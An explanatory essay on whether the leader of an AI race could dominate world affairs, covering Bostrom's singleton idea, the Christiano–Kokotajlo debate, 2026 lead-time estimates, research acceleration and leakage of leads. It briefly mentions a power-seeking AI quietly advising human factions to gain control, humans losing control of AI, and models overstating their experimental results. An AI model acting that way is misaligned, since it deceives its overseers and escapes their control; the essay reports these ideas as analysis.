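# Winner-take-all outcomes in an AI race and the influence of the leading actor

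## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

In a winner-take-all outcome in artificial intelligence (AI), a single actor gets so far ahead in building advanced AI that it can then decide other major questions alone or almost alone. The actor could be a state, a company, a coalition, a small group of people inside any of these, or an AI system with goals of its own. The questions could include what rules apply to other powerful technologies and who may settle space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the core of the idea in the early 2000s. By 2026, American politicians and AI executives were using a shorter and vaguer form of it to argue about how fast to build AI.

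In a rough version of the scenario, two companies in rival countries build AI of similar quality, one about six months behind the other. The leading company trains a system that can do the work of its own research staff. It runs many thousands of copies to design the next system, and a year's work now takes a month. By the time the second company has automated its own research, the first is several generations ahead. The first company's government uses the new systems for cyberattack, drones, missile defence and factory design. Other governments can neither match these weapons nor deter their use, so they obey an order to shut down their own AI programmes. The winner no longer has to bargain with anyone, and it decides which biological research may go ahead anywhere in the world and which countries may send machines to the asteroid belt.

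*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the expectation of something like a winner-take-all outcome the "dominance doctrine", and contrasts it with two others. Holders of the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same pace of progress but think humans will lose control of the result. Holders of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance of power between countries.

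The leader is whoever has the most capable AI at a given time, and a follower is anyone behind it. Lead time is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. Growth in such a period might be superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises over time, for example from 3 percent a year to 6 and then 12, instead of staying constant as in exponential growth. Diffusion is the spread of technology from leader to followers by trade, publication, imitation or theft. Lock-in means that a choice or set of values becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time.

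### The six premises

The claim that a winner of the AI race would shape everything else breaks into six steps:

1. One actor gains a large lead in AI.
2. The lead yields military or economic dominance.
3. Rivals do not prevent this, whether by catching up, by sabotage, by war or by agreement.
4. The winner uses its position.
5. The position lets the winner decide other major questions, and not only questions about AI.
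6. The winner's influence lasts.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A company could build by far the best AI but rent it to anyone at a modest price, so that its customers grow stronger too. A state on course for dominance could lose its data centres to a rival's sabotage. A government with overwhelming power could decline to use it, or its own officers and engineers could refuse to help. Even the first step is not simple, because very capable AI does not by itself produce a leading actor. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, points out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, if different parties control different copies.

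The six premises are also less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If, purely for illustration, each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the whole claim has a chance of about 26 percent. At 95 percent for each premise, the figure is about 74 percent. The calculation uses conditional chances because the premises can depend on one another. For example, a very fast intelligence explosion would enlarge the lead and also leave rivals less time to react, so someone who expects one should not treat a large lead and the failure of rivals as independent.

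### A strong and a weak version

The claim that the winner of the AI race will shape the future can be strong or weak. In the strong version, the winner can overrule everyone else. In the weak version, the leader only has disproportionate influence, meaning far more say than its population or share of the world economy would suggest. The strong version requires all six premises in a demanding form, while the weak version can hold even if no actor becomes dominant.

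| Premise | What the strong version needs | What the weak version needs |
|---|---|---|
| A large lead | A gap too wide for any rival to close in time | A lead that others would pay or concede something to share |
| Dominance | Power greater than that of all rivals together | Nothing |
| Failure of rivals | Complete failure | Rivals may resist and stay close behind, so long as they do not cancel the advantage |
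| Use of the position | The winner imposes its will | The leader bargains, sets terms of access or acts first |
| Say over other questions | A decision that stands whatever others want | A larger voice than others have |
| Duration | Long enough to outlast attempts to undo the decision | Long enough to cover the moment of decision |

The last row implies that a leader with a few years of outsized influence could have a permanent effect if the choices made in those years lock in, for instance because a first treaty or settlement sets the pattern for later ones. So the stakes can be large even under the weak version, which makes only a modest claim about power.

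American controls on computer chips illustrate weak-version influence. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and AI software without waiting for other countries to agree. Few states could have done this and made the rest of the industry take notice. Yet Max Scott observes in *Beyond the Space Race* that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek went on innovating around the limits. The United States changed the options open to others without being able to decide what they did.

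### What "winning" can mean

People use the word "win" for positions of very different strength, which causes much confusion. A firm dominates a market when it has most of the customers and can set prices or standards without much regard to competitors, as Google has long done in web search. Such a firm is still subject to courts and tax authorities. In 2024, a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly.

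A first-mover advantage is whatever a firm or country gains by arriving early, such as patents, experience or loyal customers. It may not last. Amazon sold books online before the big American bookshop chains did and stayed ahead of them, but Netscape lost its early lead in web browsers within a few years. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a much more durable lead, a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer close it. A country might reach that point if its automated factories kept building more automated factories and nobody else could do the same soon enough.

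Hegemony is a relation between states in which one has so much more power than the others that it sets most of the rules, though the others keep their own governments and armies and can still say no. The usual example is the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. It shaped trade and finance across most of the world, but it could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. Some people hope AI will lead to this kind of hegemony. In an earlier essay, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage.

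Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages great enough to permit complete world domination. History offers no undisputed global case, so writers use regional ones. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Spanish conquests are an imperfect comparison, however. When a reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro under Grace's post, others objected that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success and that far more than a few hundred men fought on the Spanish side, since many local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI seeking power could also find human allies, and might end up in control after a war between human factions that it had quietly advised.

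The last term is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Possible examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. A singleton does not have to come from a race. Bostrom allows that one could form because all advanced cultures come to share the same values, or because a self-enforcing moral code spreads to everyone. A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity rather than a world order,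 and it leads to a singleton only if its holder chooses to use it that way.

### From a philosopher's note to a presidential slogan

Bostrom's 2005 note, which writes up remarks he first published in 2002, is mainly about coordination rather than AI. Bostrom argues that a world with many independent powers may be unable to stop arms races, a scramble for space that wastes resources everyone might have shared, or slow evolutionary pressures towards a future nobody wants. A singleton, meaning a single authority, could stop all three. So from the start, other dangerous technologies and the settlement of space, the two questions now raised about the winner of an AI race, were discussed as problems a singleton might solve.

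Bostrom also listed the dangers of a singleton. When one state ruins its economy today, people emigrate, rivals overtake it, and better-run countries serve as models for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections. He thought a singleton could plausibly result from a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology, since the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. He judged it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. That estimate covers every route, including the gradual progression from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, so it is not a forecast that anyone will win an AI race.

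Bostrom took up the narrower question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Grace's summary, he asks in the fifth chapter whether a single AI project will get to dictate the future. He splits this into two questions, whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. The size of the gap between projects determines the answer to the first. A faster takeoff widens the gap, and the spread of ideas narrows it. A government may also seize or regulate the winnings. Bostrom also distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it, which can be far smaller.

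One of the chapter's arguments is that a short lead might be enough because, if progress accelerates, a project that starts only just behind can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower, and that ratio stays constant. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable, even though the follower has not slowed down.

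The disagreement still centers on an argument that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made in reply to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, and that a small group with a technical advantage will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size. The group will usually want to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it. The gains from sharing are smaller in wartime, but Christiano expects coalitions to pool technology even then, until at most a handful of factions remain. Anyone who predicts a decisive strategic advantage therefore has to explain why AI is unusual. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought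 conceivable but unlikely. A reader answered that a project need not outproduce the world if it can outfight the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. By the same reasoning as his estimate, a project that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain to outcompete the rest of the world.

For some years this debate stayed among philosophers and researchers, but companies then picked up a commercial version of it. Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues quote from press reports, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.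 According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI later that year. On July 23, 2025 the US government published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan", with more than 90 policy actions. Scott traces the plan's language to a winner-takes-all view of capitalism, in which one side's innovation is the other side's loss.

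The slogan appeared in September 2026, during a dispute about slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies hold back the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He argued that democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, a limit that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?*. On this view, if the lead is eight months, American companies can slow down by up to eight months to work on safety, but China would take the lead if they slowed by nine. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects in the lead would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", and gave AI-driven drones as an example.

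President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown within days. At the Doonbeg resort he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Rendall and colleagues give the version in capitals, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and report his assurance that the United States is leading China and everyone else. In a run of posts on September 14, he also argued that slowing down would squander the lead over China (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). A week later he rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised to keep racing towards undisputed global leadership (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

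Trump and Amodei disagree about how fast to develop AI but agree that it matters enormously who is first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November, Amodei (2026) called for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself and repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei identifies a way that a lead in AI could bring military power, whereas Trump's slogan doesn't explain how leading in AI would lead to winning anything else. The slogan could refer to hegemony, a decisive strategic advantage, or just a good year for American software companies.

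Bauschard calls even Amodei's version an incomplete chain, and asks what the lead is supposed to be in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, engineers, factories and supply lines, and a benchmark score provides none of them. He thinks the lead that would matter is a specific gap in what one side can do to the other. If China could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the intrusion nor recover from it, China would have a serious strategic advantage, regardless of which country's models scored higher on benchmarks.

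### Whether AI is a race at all

The blogger Scott Alexander raises a more basic objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, which is that most technologies have no finish line. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, and he got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla came later and matter just as much. Nobody can say who won the computer race, and the centre of chip manufacturing ended up in Taiwan. In each case the balance of power between countries stayed about where it was.

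Alexander grants that some military technologies are different. Nuclear weapons are binary, he explains, because a country either has them or does not, and there is no slightly worse bomb that destroys half a city. Most technologies are more like the stealth bomber. When the United States built one, its enemies had somewhat less stealthy planes. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI has somewhat worse AI. Scott makes a related point about the space race, which had public milestones such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon. AGI has no agreed definition, so people may realise only gradually that it has arrived, with no moment at which anyone has won.

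The reply is that AI may differ from cars and computers because it can speed up its own development. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the leader can use its better systems to improve the next ones. Amadori and colleagues describe the resulting belief that the first actor to cross that threshold, even with a small lead, can turn that lead into one that nobody can close. Alexander accepts this as the exception to his rule. He writes that in a fast enough takeoff, China could be six months ahead one night and have fusion and starships the next morning.

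He thought the exception unlikely, because computing power so often limits AI progress. He also argued that, whether or not the exception applies, the race is a poor reason to neglect safety. If AI is an ordinary technology, there is little to win, and a country that falls behind can steal the technology and catch up. If AI can leap far beyond human ability overnight, nobody will have time to check that it still does what its makers want, and the winner of the race will probably lose control of it. He doubted that the winner's identity would matter much amid the abundance that followed, as long as the winner was not a sadist, but he conceded that somebody would still have to decide who gets the closest star systems and when people may have children.

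Alexander's dilemma is strong against anyone who believes in one of its two extremes, but weaker against the cases in between, which look more relevant now than when he was writing, before GPT-5. In September 2026 Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, chiefly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. That feedback loop runs over months, so people can still test each model and argue about it. A loop of that speed can produce a winner without a finish line, as long as the leader's advantage keeps growing. It would also give followers time to start their own loops, which an overnight leap would not.

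The examples of cars and computers hardly count against the weak version in any case. American carmakers never ruled the world, but for decades they had a great deal of influence over how other countries built cars and roads. Taiwan, with some 23 million people, is far more important than its size alone would make it because of its place in chip manufacturing. Whether the strong version holds depends on how fast automated research widens the leader's advantage compared with how fast publication, imitation and theft reduce it.

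## How large the leader's lead could become

At the end of 2026 no AI developer was far ahead of all the others, at least in the models outsiders could test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. In October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Opus 5.5 came first on only three of the nine tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came first on another, which tests command-line work. How much a customer spent on running a model affected its score more than which of the top companies had made it. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its low-effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task.

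### Gaps measured in months

A difference in scores doesn't show how long a follower would need to catch up, so researchers estimate that time by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's newest one. Most of these comparisons are between closed models and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparisons also roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States.

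*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, reported somewhat longer lags. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model from June 2026 matched an American one from December 2025.

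| Follower | Estimate by | Lag behind the best closed or US models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US), December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3 (China), hacking only, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China), June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 months on hacking |
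| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China), April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |

Much of the variation in estimates of the lead comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions and answers in October, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. That same month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

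A leader can score far higher than its rivals and still be only months ahead. In July, British and American government testers gave a set of hacking tasks to Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The British testers had earlier estimated that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, and The Decoder reports that the July results fit that estimate, so the leaders had more than doubled their score within months.

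Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they keep private. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 offers some evidence about such models because it included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use when it came out. On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, Anthropic's public model Opus 4.8 scored 38, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 was therefore 19 points, compared with Opus 4.8's 17-point lead over GLM-5.2. But the public GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a second hacking test, by 70.5 percent to 65.6, so a private lead on one skill may not extend to others.

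A lead of this size is enough to satisfy the first premise of the weak version, but the first premise of the strong version would require the leader to start progressing faster than everyone else.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

A lead in months can be converted into a difference in ability if the rate of progress is known. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) does this with task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length doubles about every 5.5 months among closed models. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 0.8). A six-month lead would make the ratio about 2.1. That advantage is real but not overwhelming, and the two models would still be competitors.

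Now suppose the leader automates its research and starts advancing ten times as fast as before. The follower learns nothing from the leader, keeps its old pace, and reaches the same point six months later, when its research also speeds up tenfold. The table measures progress in months of research at the old pace, starting from the point at which a developer automates.

| Calendar time since the leader automated | Leader | Follower | Gap |
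|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 months | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 9 months | 90 | 30 | 60 |

By the time the follower automates, the leader has made five years' worth of progress. The lead time is still six months, because the follower will need only that long to reach the leader's current level, but the gap in ability is much larger. If the task-length trend held over that much progress, which is not certain, the leader's AI could manage tasks about 1,900 times as long as the follower's. If the follower's AI could do twelve-hour jobs, the leader's could do jobs that take a person more than eleven working years.

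In the same example, secrets would have to leak much faster to keep the race close. At the old pace of research, a follower that learns everything six months late is six months of research behind. At ten times that pace, it would have to learn everything within about 18 days to be no further behind.

In the table, the gap stops growing once both sides have automated. Whether it would really stop depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further AI progress. Suppose the ability of a developer's AI, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power p, and one developer is six months behind another. If p is less than 1, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's falls towards 1, and the lead matters less every year. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays the same. If p is greater than 1, growth is superexponential and the ratio keeps rising, although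 the lead is still six months.

With p equal to 2, for instance, the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, and ability at any moment is inversely proportional to the time left until then. A leader with 12 months left is 1.5 times as capable as a follower with 18. Eleven months later, the leader has one month left, the follower has seven, and the leader is seven times as capable. In reality, a shortage of chips, electricity or new ideas would stop this growth before ability became infinite, but the follower may be in serious trouble by then.

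### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The companies' own figures show AI doing a growing share of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents (AI programs that work through long tasks by themselves) completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs. But they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) notes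 in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

AI's success at tasks can overstate how much it speeds up research, because the work it can't do still takes as long as before. Suppose, generously, that agents took over 46 percent of all research work at OpenAI and finished it instantly. Research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 divided by 0.54). In the example above, the leader would make 11 months' worth of progress in its six-month head start, rather than 60 months' worth. OpenAI expects its overall pace to rise by less than its counts of code and experiments, since research has many bottlenecks, and its people still set the priorities and judge the results.

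Pretraining loss gives a more dramatic number. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training and before developers turn the model into an assistant. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, worked out the trend for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power would have predicted a slowdown.

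The steep line may have a more ordinary explanation than the start of an intelligence explosion. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and draw on available computing power it had not yet used. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI is catching up with where it should have been, and the line will flatten.

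Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Broader indices of capability did not break from their trend when OpenAI's loss did. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the cause, a sevenfold change in the slope of loss doesn't show that research is going seven times as fast.

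The longer record of capabilities suggests that rivals take turns in the lead. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, separates Epoch AI's capability index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and it pulled ahead. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. The blogger suspects that the second speed-up came from the same advance in reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic, though many people credit coding agents. If so, the first company to speed up lost its advantage after about a year, which is evidence against the idea that a faster start settles the race.

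Outsiders who get to look inside a company can't tell the public much. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

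According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt also said the lab credited its newest model's strong results to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI models' help in building their successors a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been counting help that the October measurements didn't pick up, or things may have changed between the two statements.

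The strongest evidence against a runaway lead comes from a direct test of invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. All this evidence fits a modest speedup in research, perhaps up to twofold, much better than a tenfold one. However, it covers only a few months, and the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish doubled over seven of those months.

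In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives general reasons to expect such a process to slow down. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts can also go only as fast as its slowest part allows. And in chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. These are reasons to think that p in the formula above is below 1, in which case a lead of fixed length becomes less important.

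The strongest argument that the lead could become large rests on better algorithms, because a company can improve them without waiting for new chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the loser, but in *Against racing to AGI* they accept that each AI system might design more efficient ways of training the next. Large leads could follow if those gains didn't soon diminish. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the growth in what models can do over the last few years, which supports this argument. But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a thousand AI systems doing research could spend much of their time waiting for access to chips.

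### How leads leak away

If most of the leader's advantage comes from algorithms, then most of it is knowledge, which spreads to competitors. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later Anthropic was narrowly ahead of OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index. Physical security could not have prevented this, because the knowledge left through publication and departing employees.

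Companies now publish far less about their methods, but secrecy has often kept them ahead for only months. OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on the method. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, and Epoch AI notes that it rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Every such open-weight release also limits how far behind anyone else can be. In December 2026, a company or government with enough chips could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and start three months behind the best public model, without doing any research of its own.

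Followers can also learn from a leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones, and that American firms are helping to supply the training data. Followers can question only the models they can reach, so a leader could prevent them from distilling its best system by keeping it for its own research, but it would give up the revenue from selling it.

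A state that steals the weights of the leader's model gets the finished product, which could narrow the lead if the state has the skill and chips to run and improve the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, and a company at the highest could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They place AI companies at about level 2 or 3, and think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could raise a company to level 4 or 5.

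In the example of the tenfold speed-up, a follower that stole the leader's system after three months would gain 33 months' worth of progress overnight and a system able to do research ten times as fast. The leader would stay ahead only if it had more chips or kept making discoveries that the follower couldn't get at. Even if the follower broke in only once and was then shut out, it would still have the automated researchers.

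### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one actor might come to dominate even if no single company leaps ahead and AI speeds up progress everywhere, gradually over several years. He was answering people who cited Christiano's argument that new technologies spread too widely for one actor to pull away.

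Kokotajlo took a soft takeoff to be something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that from the Industrial Revolution onwards, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could plausibly have conquered all the others. At the faster pace, the lead needed should shrink to between four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. A company that had one at the start and kept it for a few years could therefore become able to take over the world. He suggested that no country managed this in the nineteenth century because its rivals had decades to spy and a whole economy to spy on, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas secret and would need to do so for only a few years.

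A little over a year later he withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to acquire them. When everyone speeds up, the follower acquires the same number of ideas in less time. If the follower acquires 100 ideas a year, 300 secret ideas give the leader a three-year lead. If it acquires 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

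Kokotajlo illustrated the point with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This assumes that each side relies entirely on its own discoveries. He thought it more realistic that a leading company would make perhaps 10 percent of the new discoveries it uses and get the other 90 percent from public sources that its rivals can also read. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars along. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a period of such rapid progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

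The leader's advantage depends on how much of the acceleration belongs to the leader alone. In the worked example, the leader had all of it for six months, and the gap grew tenfold. In Kokotajlo's corrected model, almost none of it belongs to the leader alone. He still thought that one company might come to dominate if it did about 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A reader asked him whether the power to dominate might depend on the leader's stock of secret ideas, regardless of how long a lead they represent. He answered that it might, and admitted that his model was a bit janky. If the reader was right, the mistake undermines his original conclusion less, because that stock grows.

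Another reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and so might not speed up along with the technology. Kokotajlo agreed and thought this made dominance more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, though he couldn't tell whether it would outweigh the shrinking of leads. By 2025 he had come to expect fewer leaks once AIs do the research. That is plausible for the ordinary ways ideas spread, since copies of an AI don't take jobs at rival companies or discuss work with old colleagues, and a small staff could supervise thousands of them. But more of a company's knowledge would also be stored in files on its servers, and a spy who copied the right ones wouldn't need help from a disloyal engineer.

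Christiano's position was closer to Kokotajlo's than the 2019 exchange suggested. He agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not think the same of a company. As in the car analogy, one company makes only a small part of the discoveries it depends on, and most of the others are also available to the rest of the world. A country with several of the best companies makes a much larger part, and what those companies learn from one another stays within the country. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, had the top five models on Artificial Analysis's index. If a leader breaks away from the rest of the world, it is more likely to be the United States as a whole than either company alone.

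### Dominance over a rival one level behind

A leader that stays ahead may still not be far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels, with the best current systems at level 1. Advocates of racing, they argue, seem to assume that at some level N, AI lets its owner dominate everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N−1. The usual reason for believing this is that superintelligence could dominate the world of today. That may well be true, but it compares level N with level 1, not with level N−1. Similarly, a modern air force would easily defeat one from 1945, but that doesn't imply it would easily defeat one whose aircraft are five years old. A leader may need to reach level 30 while its rival is at level 15 to dominate it, with no one-level lead along the way being enough.

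They add that a leader may find it hard to get that far ahead. Citing work by Brundage and Werner, they note that extra computing power and data bring diminishing gains, which makes pushing forward harder than catching up, and that a follower can catch up even more easily by distilling the leader's models. The gaps measured in 2026 support this view. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models. If one level also takes four months of research at the current pace, a leader with a six-month lead is one and a half levels ahead.

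If the same leader had a tenfold speed-up that the follower could not copy for six months, it would be 15 levels ahead, the same gap as in their own example. Their argument is therefore very strong against predictions of dominance based on today's leads. It is much weaker against the prediction that only the leader's research will take off. The main objections to that prediction are that spies or departing engineers could take the leader's methods to rivals, and that the bottlenecks Thorstad describes could slow the research.

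Some gains in AI ability may also matter much more than others. Most gains are matters of degree, but an AI system either can or can't read a rival's encrypted orders. A system that can would give its owner a far larger advantage than a lead of a few months would normally bring. Whether a short lead is enough for dominance may depend on how many military abilities are like this.

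## From an AI lead to military dominance

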